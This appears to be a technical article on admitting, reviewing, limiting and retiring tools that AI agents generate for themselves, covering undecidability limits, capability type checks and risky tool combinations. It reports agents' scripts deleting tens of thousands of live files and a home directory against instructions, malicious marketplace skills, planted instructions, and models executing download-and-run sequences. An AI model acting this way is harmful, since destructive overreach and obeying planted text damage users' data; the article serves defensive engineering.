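# Managing tools that AI agents write for themselves: admission, activation, rollback and retirement when effects are unknown until execution

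## What generated tools are and why their effects are uncertain

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes part of an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or query a database, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write its next request. Engineers call this software the harness. It also holds the agent's settings, memory and permissions. A tool is a program that the model can call through the harness, such as one that searches the web, edits files or sends email.

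Tools need managing because they have effects. A tool has an effect when it changes or discloses anything outside its own computation, such as by writing a file, making a payment or sending a message over the network. Sorting a list in memory and returning it has no effect, but copying a customer's record to an outside server does, because it discloses the record even though the database stays the same.

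In many harnesses, people choose all the tools in advance. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of the source code of 13 coding agents, found that six fix their tools at the start of a session, while a few, among them Gemini CLI, Cline and OpenCode, can add tools while a session runs. This probably understates how many agents can add tools as they work, because an agent that can type commands into a terminal can also write a program to a file and run it, whether or not anyone has listed that program as a tool. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a harness of roughly 3,000 lines on this principle. Every action is a terminal command, and the agent can use the programs that came with the environment plus those it has saved in its workspace, so the stock of programs grows as it works.

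A generated tool is code, or a stored procedure, that an agent writes while working and can run then or later.

### How an agent makes a tool

*OpenSage* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a software kit for building agents that write their own tools. In one test setting, the agent gets a C or C++ program with a known vulnerability and has to craft an input that triggers it. If the available tools cannot produce files in the format the program reads, the agent can write a generator for that format. It uses meta-tools (tools for making tools) to write both the implementation, such as a Python module or Bash script, and metadata describing the tool, its interface, and the software it depends on. The OpenSage runtime then validates the metadata and registers the tool in the active set.

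From then on the tool sits in a tree of folders, each with a short document about its contents. An agent starts by loading only the top level. When it needs a tool, it narrows to a category, searches by keyword, inspects the candidates and calls one. On 300 of the vulnerability tasks the agents made 39 tools this way, including input generators for particular file formats and fuzzers, which feed software large numbers of odd inputs to make it fail.

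Li and colleagues describe the validation step as a check on metadata, so a tool with well-formed metadata can join the active set whatever its code would do to the files around it. The kit runs tools in containers, which are isolated environments with their own software, but the containers share a workspace so that tools can exchange data, and a tool can access the files there. The same agent writes both the code and the description, so a misunderstanding can end up in both. It is therefore useful to keep a tool's declared effects, which are listed in its description, separate from its observed effects, which are recorded when it runs.

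Some systems keep tools from one task to the next. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (2026) defines a tool as a named, callable program that the agent keeps across tasks, so that it can carry out a procedure with one call instead of reasoning through it each time. The tool library is the store that holds these programs.

Some systems build tools before a need arises. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, contrasts agents that invent a tool when the existing ones fail with agents that explore a domain and build tools ahead of any particular task. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes an industrial variant, in which a tool-making agent turns the steps of written operating procedures into fixed programs before production use and checks the candidates against cases with known answers. The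 appeal is speed and consistency, since a model no longer has to work out the same step on every run.

The idea is a few years old. Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft, worked through a curriculum of increasingly hard tasks. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that each success at a new kind of task produced a candidate for Voyager's store of skills. CREATOR, a 2023 framework, had a model first write a general function for a problem and then apply it to the particular numbers. Alita, from 2025, started with very few built-in tools and packaged new ones for reuse as its tasks required them.

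### One-off scripts, stored tools and strangers' skills

An operator should treat three things differently, though much of the writing on agent safety conflates them: a script that an agent writes and runs once, a tool that it stores for reuse, and a skill that it imports from people it knows nothing about. A skill is a stored package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes skills from tools by form, in that a skill describes a procedure while a tool supplies code to call, but origin matters more here than form.

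A one-off script runs on one input in one environment, which the agent has often just inspected, so its effects are easier to predict. But a rule about what may enter the tool library doesn't cover the script, because nobody ever decides to keep it. The distinction between one-off scripts and stored tools is also not sharp. Live-SWE-agent, a system that *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* discusses, builds utilities for editing and searching code while it repairs a software fault, and reuses them mainly in later steps of the same repair.

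A stored tool runs again on inputs its author never saw, perhaps months later and for a different agent. That agent's ability to recognise an unsafe tool is separate from whether the tool was sound when it was created.

Much of the security evidence is about imported skills, which may come from an adversary. Jiang and colleagues report on the ClawHavoc campaign, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a major agent marketplace and stole login keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser credentials. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) identifies as one weakness behind such attacks that agent frameworks typically treat whatever is in a repository as still trustworthy after publication. But skills keep changing, and an agent may pick up a new version without anyone looking at it.

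Only part of this carries over to tools that an agent writes for itself. A stored tool can also drift after approval, because its code, software dependencies and permissions can change just as an imported skill's can. The reach of a bad tool likewise depends on the permissions of the process, not on who wrote the code. But the frequency of harm does not carry over, because a marketplace attacker tries to steal and hide the theft, whereas an agent writing a helper script is ordinarily trying to finish its task, and the usual danger is a mistake. A scanner that detects concealed theft well may be little help against a clean-up script with a wrong assumption about folders. An agent can still write malicious code if hostile text in a web page or document steers it.

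### The Claude Code deletion of September 2026

In September 2026, a developer described an accident on Reddit that involved such a script. The post has since disappeared, and nobody has independently confirmed the loss, but press reports preserve a fair amount of detail.

The developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the instructions were to copy the relevant files, work on the copies, test the repairs, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The eleventh was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. An existing script, build_mirror.py, could not refresh the mirror in place, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, so the agent wrote its own clean-up script to remove the old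 copy.

The old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows feature that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the disk, and these led back to the live project. The agent's script had an incomplete safeguard against following links out of the mirror, and reports differ on what it missed. TechRadar reports that it protected the folders at junction level but not the directories nested below them. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, similarly reports that the script spared the junctions themselves but entered the nested folders and erased their contents. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* instead attributes the failure to a Python script that guarded against symbolic links, which are a different kind of pointer from junctions. Both accounts could describe the same bug, but this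 can't be confirmed without the script.

The script ran for 103 seconds and deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer identified the other 48,218 as live project files. The script also deleted files in the folder where Git, the version-control program, keeps a project's history. Git's index survived and still listed 7,221 file paths, according to Centrum.cz, but the stored contents of those files were gone. The developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. The script had already finished when the agent's message appeared ("Craig — stop and read this. I broke something").

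Reddit commenters concluded that the developer should have had a backup. That is fair, although a backup would have limited the damage without preventing the deletion. Claude Code's sandbox, which Antipov mentions, might have prevented it by restricting which files commands can reach, but the built-in version does not support Windows without WSL2, an add-on for running Linux.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a second case from 2026. Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to clear away the temporary files that agents leave behind. While testing the safeguards, the agent confirmed that a deletion command aimed at the home directory would count as dangerous. The test's clean-up step then reused the variable name from the test, so it deleted the home directory. Guillemot recovered most of his data from Git,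 session logs and other traces.

A careful reader could have found this fault in the code, because the reused name was visible there. In the case of the mirror script, however, the 614 junctions were on the developer's disk, not in the code.

### An effect depends on more than the code

It helps to write this down as a function. Let the effect of one run of a tool be

*E* = *f*(*c*, *i*, *s*, *r*)

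where *c* is the code, *i* is the input, *s* is the state of the surroundings when the run begins (files, database rows, permissions, installed software, the date), and *r* stands for the responses that outside services return while the tool runs. Lu and colleagues use a related formula for agents in general: the next state of the environment follows from the current state and the agent's action. Their model also has the agent seeing only an observation of the state, by default the text that the last command printed, and never the whole of it. For a tool it makes sense to split the action into code and input and to list the outside responses separately, since a reviewer typically has *c* in hand, a rough idea of *i*, a partial view of *s*, and nothing of *r*.

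In the mirror accident, *c* was the deletion script, *i* was the location of the old mirror, and outside responses seem to have played no part. If *s* had been an ordinary tree of folders with the same 7,332 files, the same code and input would have deleted only those files, and the developer would have had a new mirror. The junctions in *s* raised the number of deletions from 7,332 to 55,550, and a test on a copy without them would have passed.

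Outside responses also make a tool's effects hard to predict. Suppose a generated tool sends a payment request and the connection drops before a reply arrives. If the tool tries again, the customer may pay once or twice, depending on whether the first request got through and whether the payment service recognises duplicates. Neither can be determined from the tool's code. The responses also arrive one at a time, and each can change what the tool sends next, so the complete *r* doesn't exist until the run ends.

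This is the limited sense in which effects are unknown until execution. If a function only does arithmetic on its input, a reviewer who has read it and whatever it imports can know that it has no effects for any *i*, *s* or *r*. For most useful tools, reading the code shows which effects could happen under some conditions, and the run determines which of them do. An operator can also limit the possible effects from outside the code. If the clean-up script had lacked permission to delete anything in the live project, the flaw in its safeguard would have done no damage there.

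Storage makes the problem worse, because a stored tool runs with a new *s* each time. Some of the changes come from the tool's own history. The data-lake tools in *Unsupervised Tool Evolution* may rely on an index that is built once and reused, which can fall behind the data it describes. OpenSage saves snapshots of a tool's container after a run and starts later calls from them, so one run can affect the state in which the next begins. *c* can also change if it includes libraries that other people update. Unlike a one-off script, which has to be right for a single combination of input, state and responses, a stored tool has to be right for every combination it will ever run with, and nobody can list those when it enters the library.

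### The steps of managing a generated tool

Researchers divide the life of a skill in several ways. Jiang and colleagues list seven stages from discovery to update, *Agent Skill Security* lists six, and *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) lists five, with a check between creating a skill and registering it. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) covers skills from creation to decommissioning. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) has the scheme closest to ordinary software practice. In that scheme, a skill goes from draft through training and validation to staged release and monitoring, and retirement ends its use but keeps a record of its identity.

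In that last scheme, rollback means returning to an earlier release of the skill. This would not have helped the developer with the missing files, because replacing a faulty script does not restore the files it deleted. An operator concerned with effects needs rollback to return the system itself to an earlier state, and needs steps that track effects as well as code.

| Step | The question it answers |
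|---|---|
| Static review | What can anyone tell about the tool's effects from its text, without running it? |
| Combination check | Could tools that are harmless alone do harm together? |
| Trial execution | What effects does the tool have when it runs in isolation? |
| Admission | Should the tool enter the library, and on what terms? |
| Activation | May this particular task use the tool, and with which permissions? |
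| Run-time limits and records | Which effects should a checkpoint refuse, and what did the tool in fact do? |
| Rollback and compensation | Can the operator restore the earlier state, and what can offset an effect that nobody can erase? |
| Retirement | What still depends on the tool, and what has it left behind? |

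## Reviewing the code before it runs

Static review means judging a tool from its text, without running it. A person, a scanning program or a language model can do this. It happens before the tool can do any damage, and it can catch faults like the reused variable name that led to the loss of Guillemot's home directory.

Static review can't bound the effects of every tool, for two reasons. First, it is mathematically impossible for any program to correctly predict the behaviour of every other program. Operators can handle this limit by refusing some safe tools. Second, a tool's effects depend on the files, inputs and replies it receives when it runs. These aren't in the tool's code, so further analysis of the code can't reveal them.

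### Why no checker is always right

Suppose a vendor offers a perfect checker. It reads any tool, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the tool could ever delete a file. Now take any program P and build a tool T with two steps:

1. Run P to the end, inside an interpreter that blocks P's own effects.
2. Delete report.txt.

T deletes the file if and only if P halts. A perfect checker applied to T would therefore reveal whether P halts, and P could be any program.

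Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always determine whether a given program halts on a given input. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program G that reads the text of a program, uses H to determine whether that program halts on its own text, and then loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. If we run G on its own text, H's output is wrong either way, so H cannot exist, and neither can the perfect checker. Computer scientists call a question undecidable when no program can always finish and answer it correctly.

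*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the same construction to show an asymmetry between proving a violation and proving safety. If T is going to perform the deletion, running it for long enough will reveal it, so a violation always has a finite proof. But no amount of waiting proves that the deletion will never happen. One example is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since the eighteenth century, holds that no such number exists. Test runs of up to a million steps found no violation, but proving that this short program is safe would prove the conjecture.

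File deletion is one example of a general limit. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that any property of what programs do, rather than how they are written, is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it. A checker can always determine whether the letters "rm" appear in a script, because that depends only on the text, but no checker can determine for every script whether it will ever send data to another machine.

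David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, put the result in the form that matters for admitting tools. Their contract *C* specifies, among other things, which effects a tool must never attempt. Write events(*T*, *x*) for the possibly endless series of effects that tool *T* attempts on input *x*. Then

FORBIDFREE*_C*(*T*) ⟺ there is no input *x* and no effect *e* in events(*T*, *x*) such that *C* forbids *e*

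David and colleagues proved that FORBIDFREE is undecidable if a known undecidable problem can be translated into it, so that each instance of the problem becomes a tool. They verified the theorem with Lean, a program that checks proofs, but both the theorem and the Lean proof assume this translation instead of constructing it. The file-deleting tool above provides one if the tool language can express any computation, as Python and Bash can, and the contract forbids at least one effect that a tool could attempt. Most real deployments probably meet both conditions.

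The theorem covers only forbidden effects. A tool that never attempts one can still exceed its budget or contact machines outside its permitted scope. The theorem also applies only to judgments made before the tool runs. Once a tool proposes a particular effect, such as deleting one named file, checking it against the contract is decidable, and the run-time monitor that David and colleagues describe relies on this.

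### Refusing some safe tools

The halting problem rules out a single checker that always finishes and is right about every program. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular tool is safe, or building a checker that sometimes answers "I can't tell". Jiang and colleagues argue that predicting what an agent will do amounts to the halting problem, but their conclusion that nobody can quantify its risk in advance doesn't follow.

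Such a checker can be sound, meaning that it never accepts an unsafe program, if it counts every effect that it can't exclude. This is called over-approximation. Let *E*(*p*) be the set of effects that a program *p* could have on some run, and let *D* be the set that its description declares. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes computing a larger set, *Ê*(*p*), that is certain to contain *E*(*p*), and accepting the program only if *Ê*(*p*) lies within *D*. *E*(*p*) must then lie within *D* too, so an accepted program can't have an undeclared effect.

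The usual technique is abstract interpretation, in which the checker works through the program using summaries in place of actual values. It might represent a number by a range and a file path by a pattern. Suppose a tool writes to a file in the folder "reports" and takes the file's name from its input. The input could be "../payroll.csv", where the two dots lead out of the folder, so the checker has to summarise the target as a file that may lie outside "reports", and it refuses the tool. If every caller passes a plain name like "march.csv", the refusal was a false alarm, and the author can fix it by making the tool reject names that contain a slash.

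Given the tool T from the halting argument, the same checker would list the deletion as possible and refuse the tool. That is correct if P halts and a false alarm if it doesn't. David and colleagues note that a sound checker of forbidden effects cannot also be complete, meaning it cannot accept every safe tool. Pérez-Acle proves more precisely that any sound set of rules *n* bits long leaves out some safe program of about *n* bits. Adding rules lets the checker accept more safe tools, but never all of them.

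How much this matters in practice depends on which tools people write. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction comes from programs built to defeat the checker and is not typical of programs in general. A script that an agent writes to tidy a folder is unlikely to make a deletion depend on an unsolved problem in number theory. Pérez-Acle also points out that a gatekeeper only needs a list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, and can decide either way on the rest. An operator who only has to allow a few dozen kinds of helper script has a much easier problem than the theorem describes.

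Another option is to restrict the language. If a tool may only be a fixed sequence of calls, each with its target written out, a checker can list every effect the tool could request. Weaker restrictions may not be enough. Banning endless loops, for example, would guarantee that every program halts, but not that a checker could work out its effects. One version of the Goldbach program takes an even number greater than 2, tests whether it is the sum of two primes, and deletes a file if it isn't. This version always halts, but whether any input triggers the deletion is still an open problem. The restriction therefore has to cover inputs or effects as well as loops.

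A time limit also makes the question decidable in principle, because the checker can simulate the tool until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole time limit on some programs, which takes about as much computation as running them. The simulation also needs the tool's inputs, the files it will find and the replies it will get.

### What the text leaves open

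Pérez-Acle's theorem is about a gatekeeper that knows the rules and can read the code, in surroundings that never change. Real reviewers know less. Consider a short Bash script that an agent might write to clear out a working folder:

```
1  folder="$1"
2  keep=$(curl -s https://files.example.com/keep.txt)
3  cd "$folder"
4  for name in *; do
5    grep -qxF -- "$name" <<< "$keep" || rm -rf -- "$name"
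6  done
```

Anyone who knows Bash can follow every step of the script, but a reviewer can learn only half of what they want to know by reading it.

| Line | What the text settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The caller chooses the folder | Which folder the caller will name |
| 2 | The script downloads a list of names to keep from one address | What the server sends back, if anything |
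| 3 | The script moves into the folder, and carries on even if the move fails | Whether the folder exists on that day |
| 4 | The script goes through everything in the folder except hidden items | What is in the folder |
| 5 | The script deletes any item whose name is not on the list, with everything inside it | Which items those are, and whether one of them contains another disk |

In the notation of the previous section, the open entries are *i* for line 1, *r* for line 2 and *s* for the rest. Some combinations of these can make the script delete the wrong files. If the folder doesn't exist, line 3 fails and the script deletes files in the directory where it started. If the server is down, the list is empty and the script deletes everything that isn't hidden. The same happens if the server returns an error page, or a correct list with Windows line endings, because no name matches exactly.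 If someone has attached a network drive inside one of the subfolders, line 5 will empty the drive too, much as the mirror script followed the junctions into the live project.

A good reviewer would insist that the script stop if it can't enter the folder, or if the download fails or is empty. The reviewer can identify both repairs just by reading the script, and finding such repairs is a large part of what makes review worthwhile. Automated tools can help. According to *Caruca* (2025), *ShellCheck* looks for common bugs in shell scripts, including commands that would delete a system directory. With the repairs, the script checks some of the unknowns when it runs, but the reviewer still doesn't know whether the list will be right or where the network drive is.

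Reviewing shell scripts leaves a further gap, because most of their effects happen inside other programs. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a shell that takes requests in plain language, separates the code that joins commands, which a program can analyse in full, from the external commands. In the script above, the loop joins commands, while curl, grep and rm are external programs. Shseer, another checker that *Caruca* discusses, goes further than ShellCheck by working out how a script would change the files on disk. To do that, it needs a complete specification of each command, including what must be true of the files before it runs and what will be true afterwards. An operator can supply one for rm, but a program that the agent made last week probably won't have one.

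Checking the disk during review helps only until the disk changes. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use, and for a stored tool it may last months. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, gives a related example in which versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had said whether to trust the project. Anthropic has since fixed this.

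Sometimes even the code is unavailable at review, because an agent following a skill's written instructions composes the actual commands itself. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) compared the commands written in 40 skills with those that a live agent, Claude Sonnet 5, issued while following them. The agent almost never ran a command exactly as written. Most of the differences may be harmless, but someone who reviewed only the document would rarely have seen the exact commands that ran. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, make the broader point that an agent can revise its memory, plans and generated code as it runs, so what is being analyzed may not be fixed beforehand. A generated tool that makes no model calls is easier to review in this respect, because the operator can at least store the exact code that the reviewer read.

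### How often agents write unsafe code

How much this matters depends on how often agents make mistakes, and the best evidence on that comes from benchmarks of ordinary software work. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 105 tasks drawn from the history of 41 open-source C and C++ projects. Each task starts from the code as it was just before a human programmer introduced a memory-safety vulnerability, a bug in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. The agent has to implement the same requirement as the programmer did, and the instructions don't mention security.

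They ran the project's own tests to check that each solution behaved like the human one. They then ran a program written to trigger the original vulnerability, to see whether the agent had repeated it, and used Semgrep, a static scanner, to look for new security problems. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced a correct and secure solution in 23.8% of tasks and a functionally correct one in 46.7%, so nearly half of its working solutions had the original vulnerability or a scanner warning. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), which used a different benchmark, found exploitable vulnerabilities in over 70% of the functionally correct code.

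These rates may not carry over to generated tools. The 23.8% comes from the five models in *SecureVibeBench*, which all date from 2025 and are now about a year old. Chen and colleagues chose places where a human had already made a mistake, which makes the tasks harder than average. A memory bug in a C library is also a different danger from a clean-up script that deletes too much. But passing functional tests is probably weak evidence of safety for generated tools too, because the tests check whether the code does its job and seldom check what else it does.

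Scanner warnings are also weak evidence. Chen and colleagues examined 120 of the programs that Semgrep had flagged and found that 11.4% were truly vulnerable, 39.0% were risky under particular conditions, and 49.6% were fine. A person who checked every such warning would spend about half their effort on false alarms.

### Checking types and permissions

A compiler can rule out some errors in generated code. In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent's program contains gaps for the model to fill. Each gap comes with a task in plain words and a type, which states what kind of value the code must produce, such as a whole number or a list of names. When the program reaches a gap, the model writes Scala code, and the compiler checks it as if a programmer had written it at that spot. The code runs only if it passes. Otherwise, the model receives the compiler's error messages and tries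 again.

The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, an account has a balance of 100, and the task is to subtract 50 and return the new balance. The model's code subtracts 50 but then returns a sentence containing the balance, where the gap requires a number. In a language like Python, the subtraction would usually have happened before anyone noticed the mistake. LACUNA rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100.

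An optional feature called capture checking extends this from the kind of result to the permissions that the code uses. A program can read a file or open a network connection only if it holds a capability, which is a value that stands for that permission. A function's type records which capabilities it uses. If the surrounding program makes a capability for reading files available in the gap, but none for the network, the compiler rejects any code there that tries to send file contents over the network. It also rejects a function that would carry a temporary capability out of the block of code where it was available. Without this check, a stored tool might keep access to a file after the task that needed it had ended.

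Zhao and colleagues wrote about 400 test cases, some with valid code and some with typical mistakes, and the checker handled all of them correctly. In live use with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it rejected 8.6% of the generated code on a research benchmark and 22.4% on simulated customer service for a shop. These rates don't measure how much harm the checker prevented, because it also rejects code for mistakes such as a misspelled name. The researchers also planted hostile instructions in the material that agents read, and by the counts in their results, 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded across two models. They give no figure for the same agents without the protection, so it is hard to know how much of the low success rate was due to the compiler.

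This approach reduces performance. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 customer-service tasks, while the benchmark's standard agent solved 90.0%, although Zhao and colleagues describe the results as on par. Models that are weaker at programming do worse still. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the compiler rejected 3.2% of the code in the shop domain and 89% in the telecoms domain.

Zhao and colleagues also describe limits to the guarantee. Code that passes the type check can still do the wrong thing. The permissions are only as narrow as the developer makes them. Scala has features that get around the check, such as launching an outside program, so the developer must turn on a "safe mode" that forbids them. And the compiler can't tell whether the code will ever finish. If the clean-up script were rewritten for this system, with a capability for one folder and none for the network,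 the compiler would reject the download in line 2. It would still accept code that deletes the wrong files within the folder, and whether a link could lead out of the folder would depend on how carefully someone had written the library behind the capability.

### Scanners, dependency checks and model reviewers

Most generated tools are written in Python or Bash, for which an operator has no such compiler. A simpler check is to list the operations the code could perform, such as writing files, contacting network addresses and launching programs, and compare the list with the tool's description. Any operation the description doesn't mention is a reason to refuse the tool or ask for an explanation.

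How far an operator can trust the list depends on how the scanner handles what it can't resolve, such as a command that the tool assembles from pieces of text while it runs, or a web address that it reads from a file. An over-approximating checker of the kind Metere describes would record that the command could be anything. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes SkillFortify, a scanner that collects only the commands, addresses and code that it finds written out, and acknowledges that its proof doesn't cover anything assembled at run time. An empty list from such a scanner means only that it found none of these written out. An operator can partly make up for this by refusing any tool that builds commands from text. Agents can usually avoid writing tools that do this.

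SkillFortify also checks dependencies, the outside libraries that a tool loads. This check can show which libraries and versions the tool requires and whether any of them is on a list of known problems. It cannot detect faults that nobody has reported. The result applies only to the versions that the reviewer saw, so the tool should specify exact versions instead of loading the newest ones.

Language models can consider a tool's purpose as well as look for suspicious patterns in its code. They can notice that a tool described as a report formatter also reads login keys, or that a clean-up script carries on after a failed command. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) says that model reviewers extend the search beyond suspicious code to the instructions around it, but that their verdicts are inferences from the text, not confirmed by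 execution. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) adds that some malicious skills misbehave only in certain environments, which a reviewer of the text may miss. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports that malicious skills disguised by researchers got past most install-time scanners.

There is little research on how well any of these checks work on tools that agents write for themselves. Of the 39 papers Rashidi collected on the security of running coding agents, only one was mainly about static analysis of agent-generated code. Until there is more research, it seems sensible to ask a model reviewer to list the conditions under which the tool would do harm, which is more useful than a verdict of safe or unsafe. For the clean-up script, the list would include a missing folder, an empty download and an attached drive. An operator can set up all three in a trial.

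## Checking combinations of tools

Suppose a tool library holds one tool that reads files and returns their contents, and another that sends messages over the network. The operator forbids any tool from doing both, because such a tool could send private files to an outside server. Both tools pass when checked separately, but the pair fails because an agent that can call both can read a file with one and send it with the other.

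The reviewers made no mistake, but the operator applied the rule to each tool separately, while the danger depends on everything the agent can call during a task. The agent can also make the combination permanent by writing a third tool that calls the other two. A composite is either a tool that calls other tools or a set of tools that an agent uses together in one task.

### Why two safe sets can make an unsafe one

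Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turned this kind of example into a theorem. Each ability is a node, and a rule such as {*a*, *b*} → *c* means that a system with both *a* and *b* can also do *c*. To find everything a system can do, start with its set of abilities *A*, add the result of every rule whose requirements are all in the set, and repeat until nothing changes. The final set is called the closure of *A*, or cl(*A*). If *F* is the set of forbidden abilities, then

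*A* is safe ⟺ cl(*A*) and *F* have no ability in common

The smallest counterexample needs three abilities: reading files (*a*), sending data over the network (*b*) and leaking a file (*x*). The only rule is {*a*, *b*} → *x*, and only *x* is forbidden. Then

cl({*a*}) = {*a*}, cl({*b*}) = {*b*}, cl({*a*, *b*}) = {*a*, *b*, *x*}

The sets {*a*} and {*b*} are both safe, but their union isn't. This one example proves that safety is non-compositional, meaning that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied this kind of privilege escalation for decades.

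The theorem is still useful because it shows which models cannot represent the problem. Engineers often draw dependencies as a graph in which an arrow from one ability to another means that the first is enough to get the second. In such a graph, a system with *a* and *b* can reach *x* only if a path leads to *x* from *a* alone or from *b* alone. The graph must therefore either mark a harmless ability as dangerous or leave out the dangerous pair. An extra node for "*a* and *b* together" would fix this, but engineers must already know that the combination matters to add it.

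A check of every pair of tools is different from a graph of pairs, and it would catch this example. But it can miss dangers that involve more than two tools. Suppose the rules are {*a*, *b*} → *c* and {*c*, *d*} → *x*, and three tools supply *a*, *b* and *d*, one each. Each rule needs only two abilities, but reaching *x* takes all three tools.

Joint requirements seem to be common in ordinary work. Spera examined 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of tool use and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several abilities at once. This figure covers joint requirements of any kind, not only dangerous ones, and for one benchmark it relies on an automatic rule to infer what each step needed. Spera's methods are the subject of a provisional patent, so the author has an interest in the problem being common.

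### Groups of agents

Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach a similar conclusion about whole agents in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. Agents that can be proven safe on their own can still behave unsafely as a group. In their general model, an agent is unsafe if it ever asks the computer to run a program from a dangerous class. If a program is in that class, every program that computes the same thing must be in it too.

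Predicting whether an agent will do this is undecidable if running time is unlimited, as it is for a single tool. Franco and Gershenson show that the problem becomes decidable when time, context and the size of values are limited, but it is then PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

The model's definition of danger doesn't fit generated tools very well, because it classes each program once as dangerous or harmless, while a generated tool's effects can differ from run to run. The argument about lists of approved tools is probably more useful to an operator. If the list includes an interpreter, an agent can call only approved tools and still run a forbidden program by passing it to the interpreter as data.

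### How common risky pairs are

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often the problem could arise among real skills. They tried to download all 5,128 entries their crawler found on ClawHub, a public skill registry, and obtained 1,520. Their framework, SkillReact, scanned the text and code of each skill for eight abilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and launching programs. It then checked the results against ten forbidden combinations.

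On their own, 869 of the skills had a forbidden combination. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 pairs. In 47,075 of these pairs (22.25%), the two skills together had a forbidden combination. The most common, file reading plus network access, as in the opening example, appeared in 71.6% of the flagged pairs.

Many of these flags were false alarms. The scanner searched for patterns of text, so it could count an ability that a skill's documentation only mentions. Wang and colleagues sampled 200 flags, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models judged each flag, and a person then made the final decision. The person confirmed 39 as real risks, meaning that both skills had the abilities and that harm was plausible. These included only 2 of the 20 flags for file reading plus network access. After weighting for how common each combination was, Wang and colleagues estimated that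 18.2% of all flags were valid (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

A pair can have several flags. If those flags tend to be right or wrong together, the estimate implies that about 4% of the pairs, or roughly 8,600, are risky. But the audit had only one auditor, who saw both models' verdicts first and never overruled the models when they agreed. The figure could reflect any errors the models have in common.

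The rate may also be different in a private library of generated tools, which has its own mix of abilities. An agent that writes small helper scripts, for example, may produce fewer tools that use the network. The basic problem still applies, because it can arise without anyone being malicious.

### Whether models carry them out

A risky pair only makes a harmful action possible. Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would carry one out. They counted the commands that the models issued but did not check whether the attacks succeeded. In 81 trials that described abilities in outline, three Claude models attempted the forbidden action 17 times (21%). Attacks that relied on hidden instructions failed in all 27 trials.

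They then used the text of real skills to test one combination, in which the agent downloads a program, saves it and runs it. When asked directly to do this, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 trials and ran the file in 36. In a stricter rerun with nine trials per model, Haiku issued the full sequence every time, Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight trials and refused once, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so these rates are mainly useful for showing how much models differ.

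The installed skills don't seem to have caused this behaviour. A control experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the request and the model mattered more. They sent the same request to six DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models and changed only which skills each model was given. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with the flagged pair. The experiment measured what the models wrote, not what they executed, and didn't include Haiku.

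The trials all steered models toward an attack, so they give little information about how often an agent doing ordinary work would accidentally combine two harmless tools in a harmful way. The 22.25% is best read as the share of pairs that a broad scanner flags as possible risks, and nobody yet has a comparable figure for accidents.

### The number of combinations

Wang and colleagues checked only pairs, and trying larger groups quickly becomes impractical. A library of 50 tools has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs and 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 triples. At one trial a minute without stopping, trying every pair once would take about 20 hours, and trying every triple once would take about 13.6 days.

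| Tools in each group | Number of groups | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 20 hours |
| 3 | 19,600 | 14 days |
| 4 | 230,300 | 160 days |
| 5 | 2,118,760 | 4 years |

With 50 tools, testing every pair once takes 1,225 trials, and testing every triple once takes 19,600. If the order of the calls matters, these rise to 2,450 and 117,600. Ignoring order, a 51st tool would add 50 pairs and 1,225 triples.

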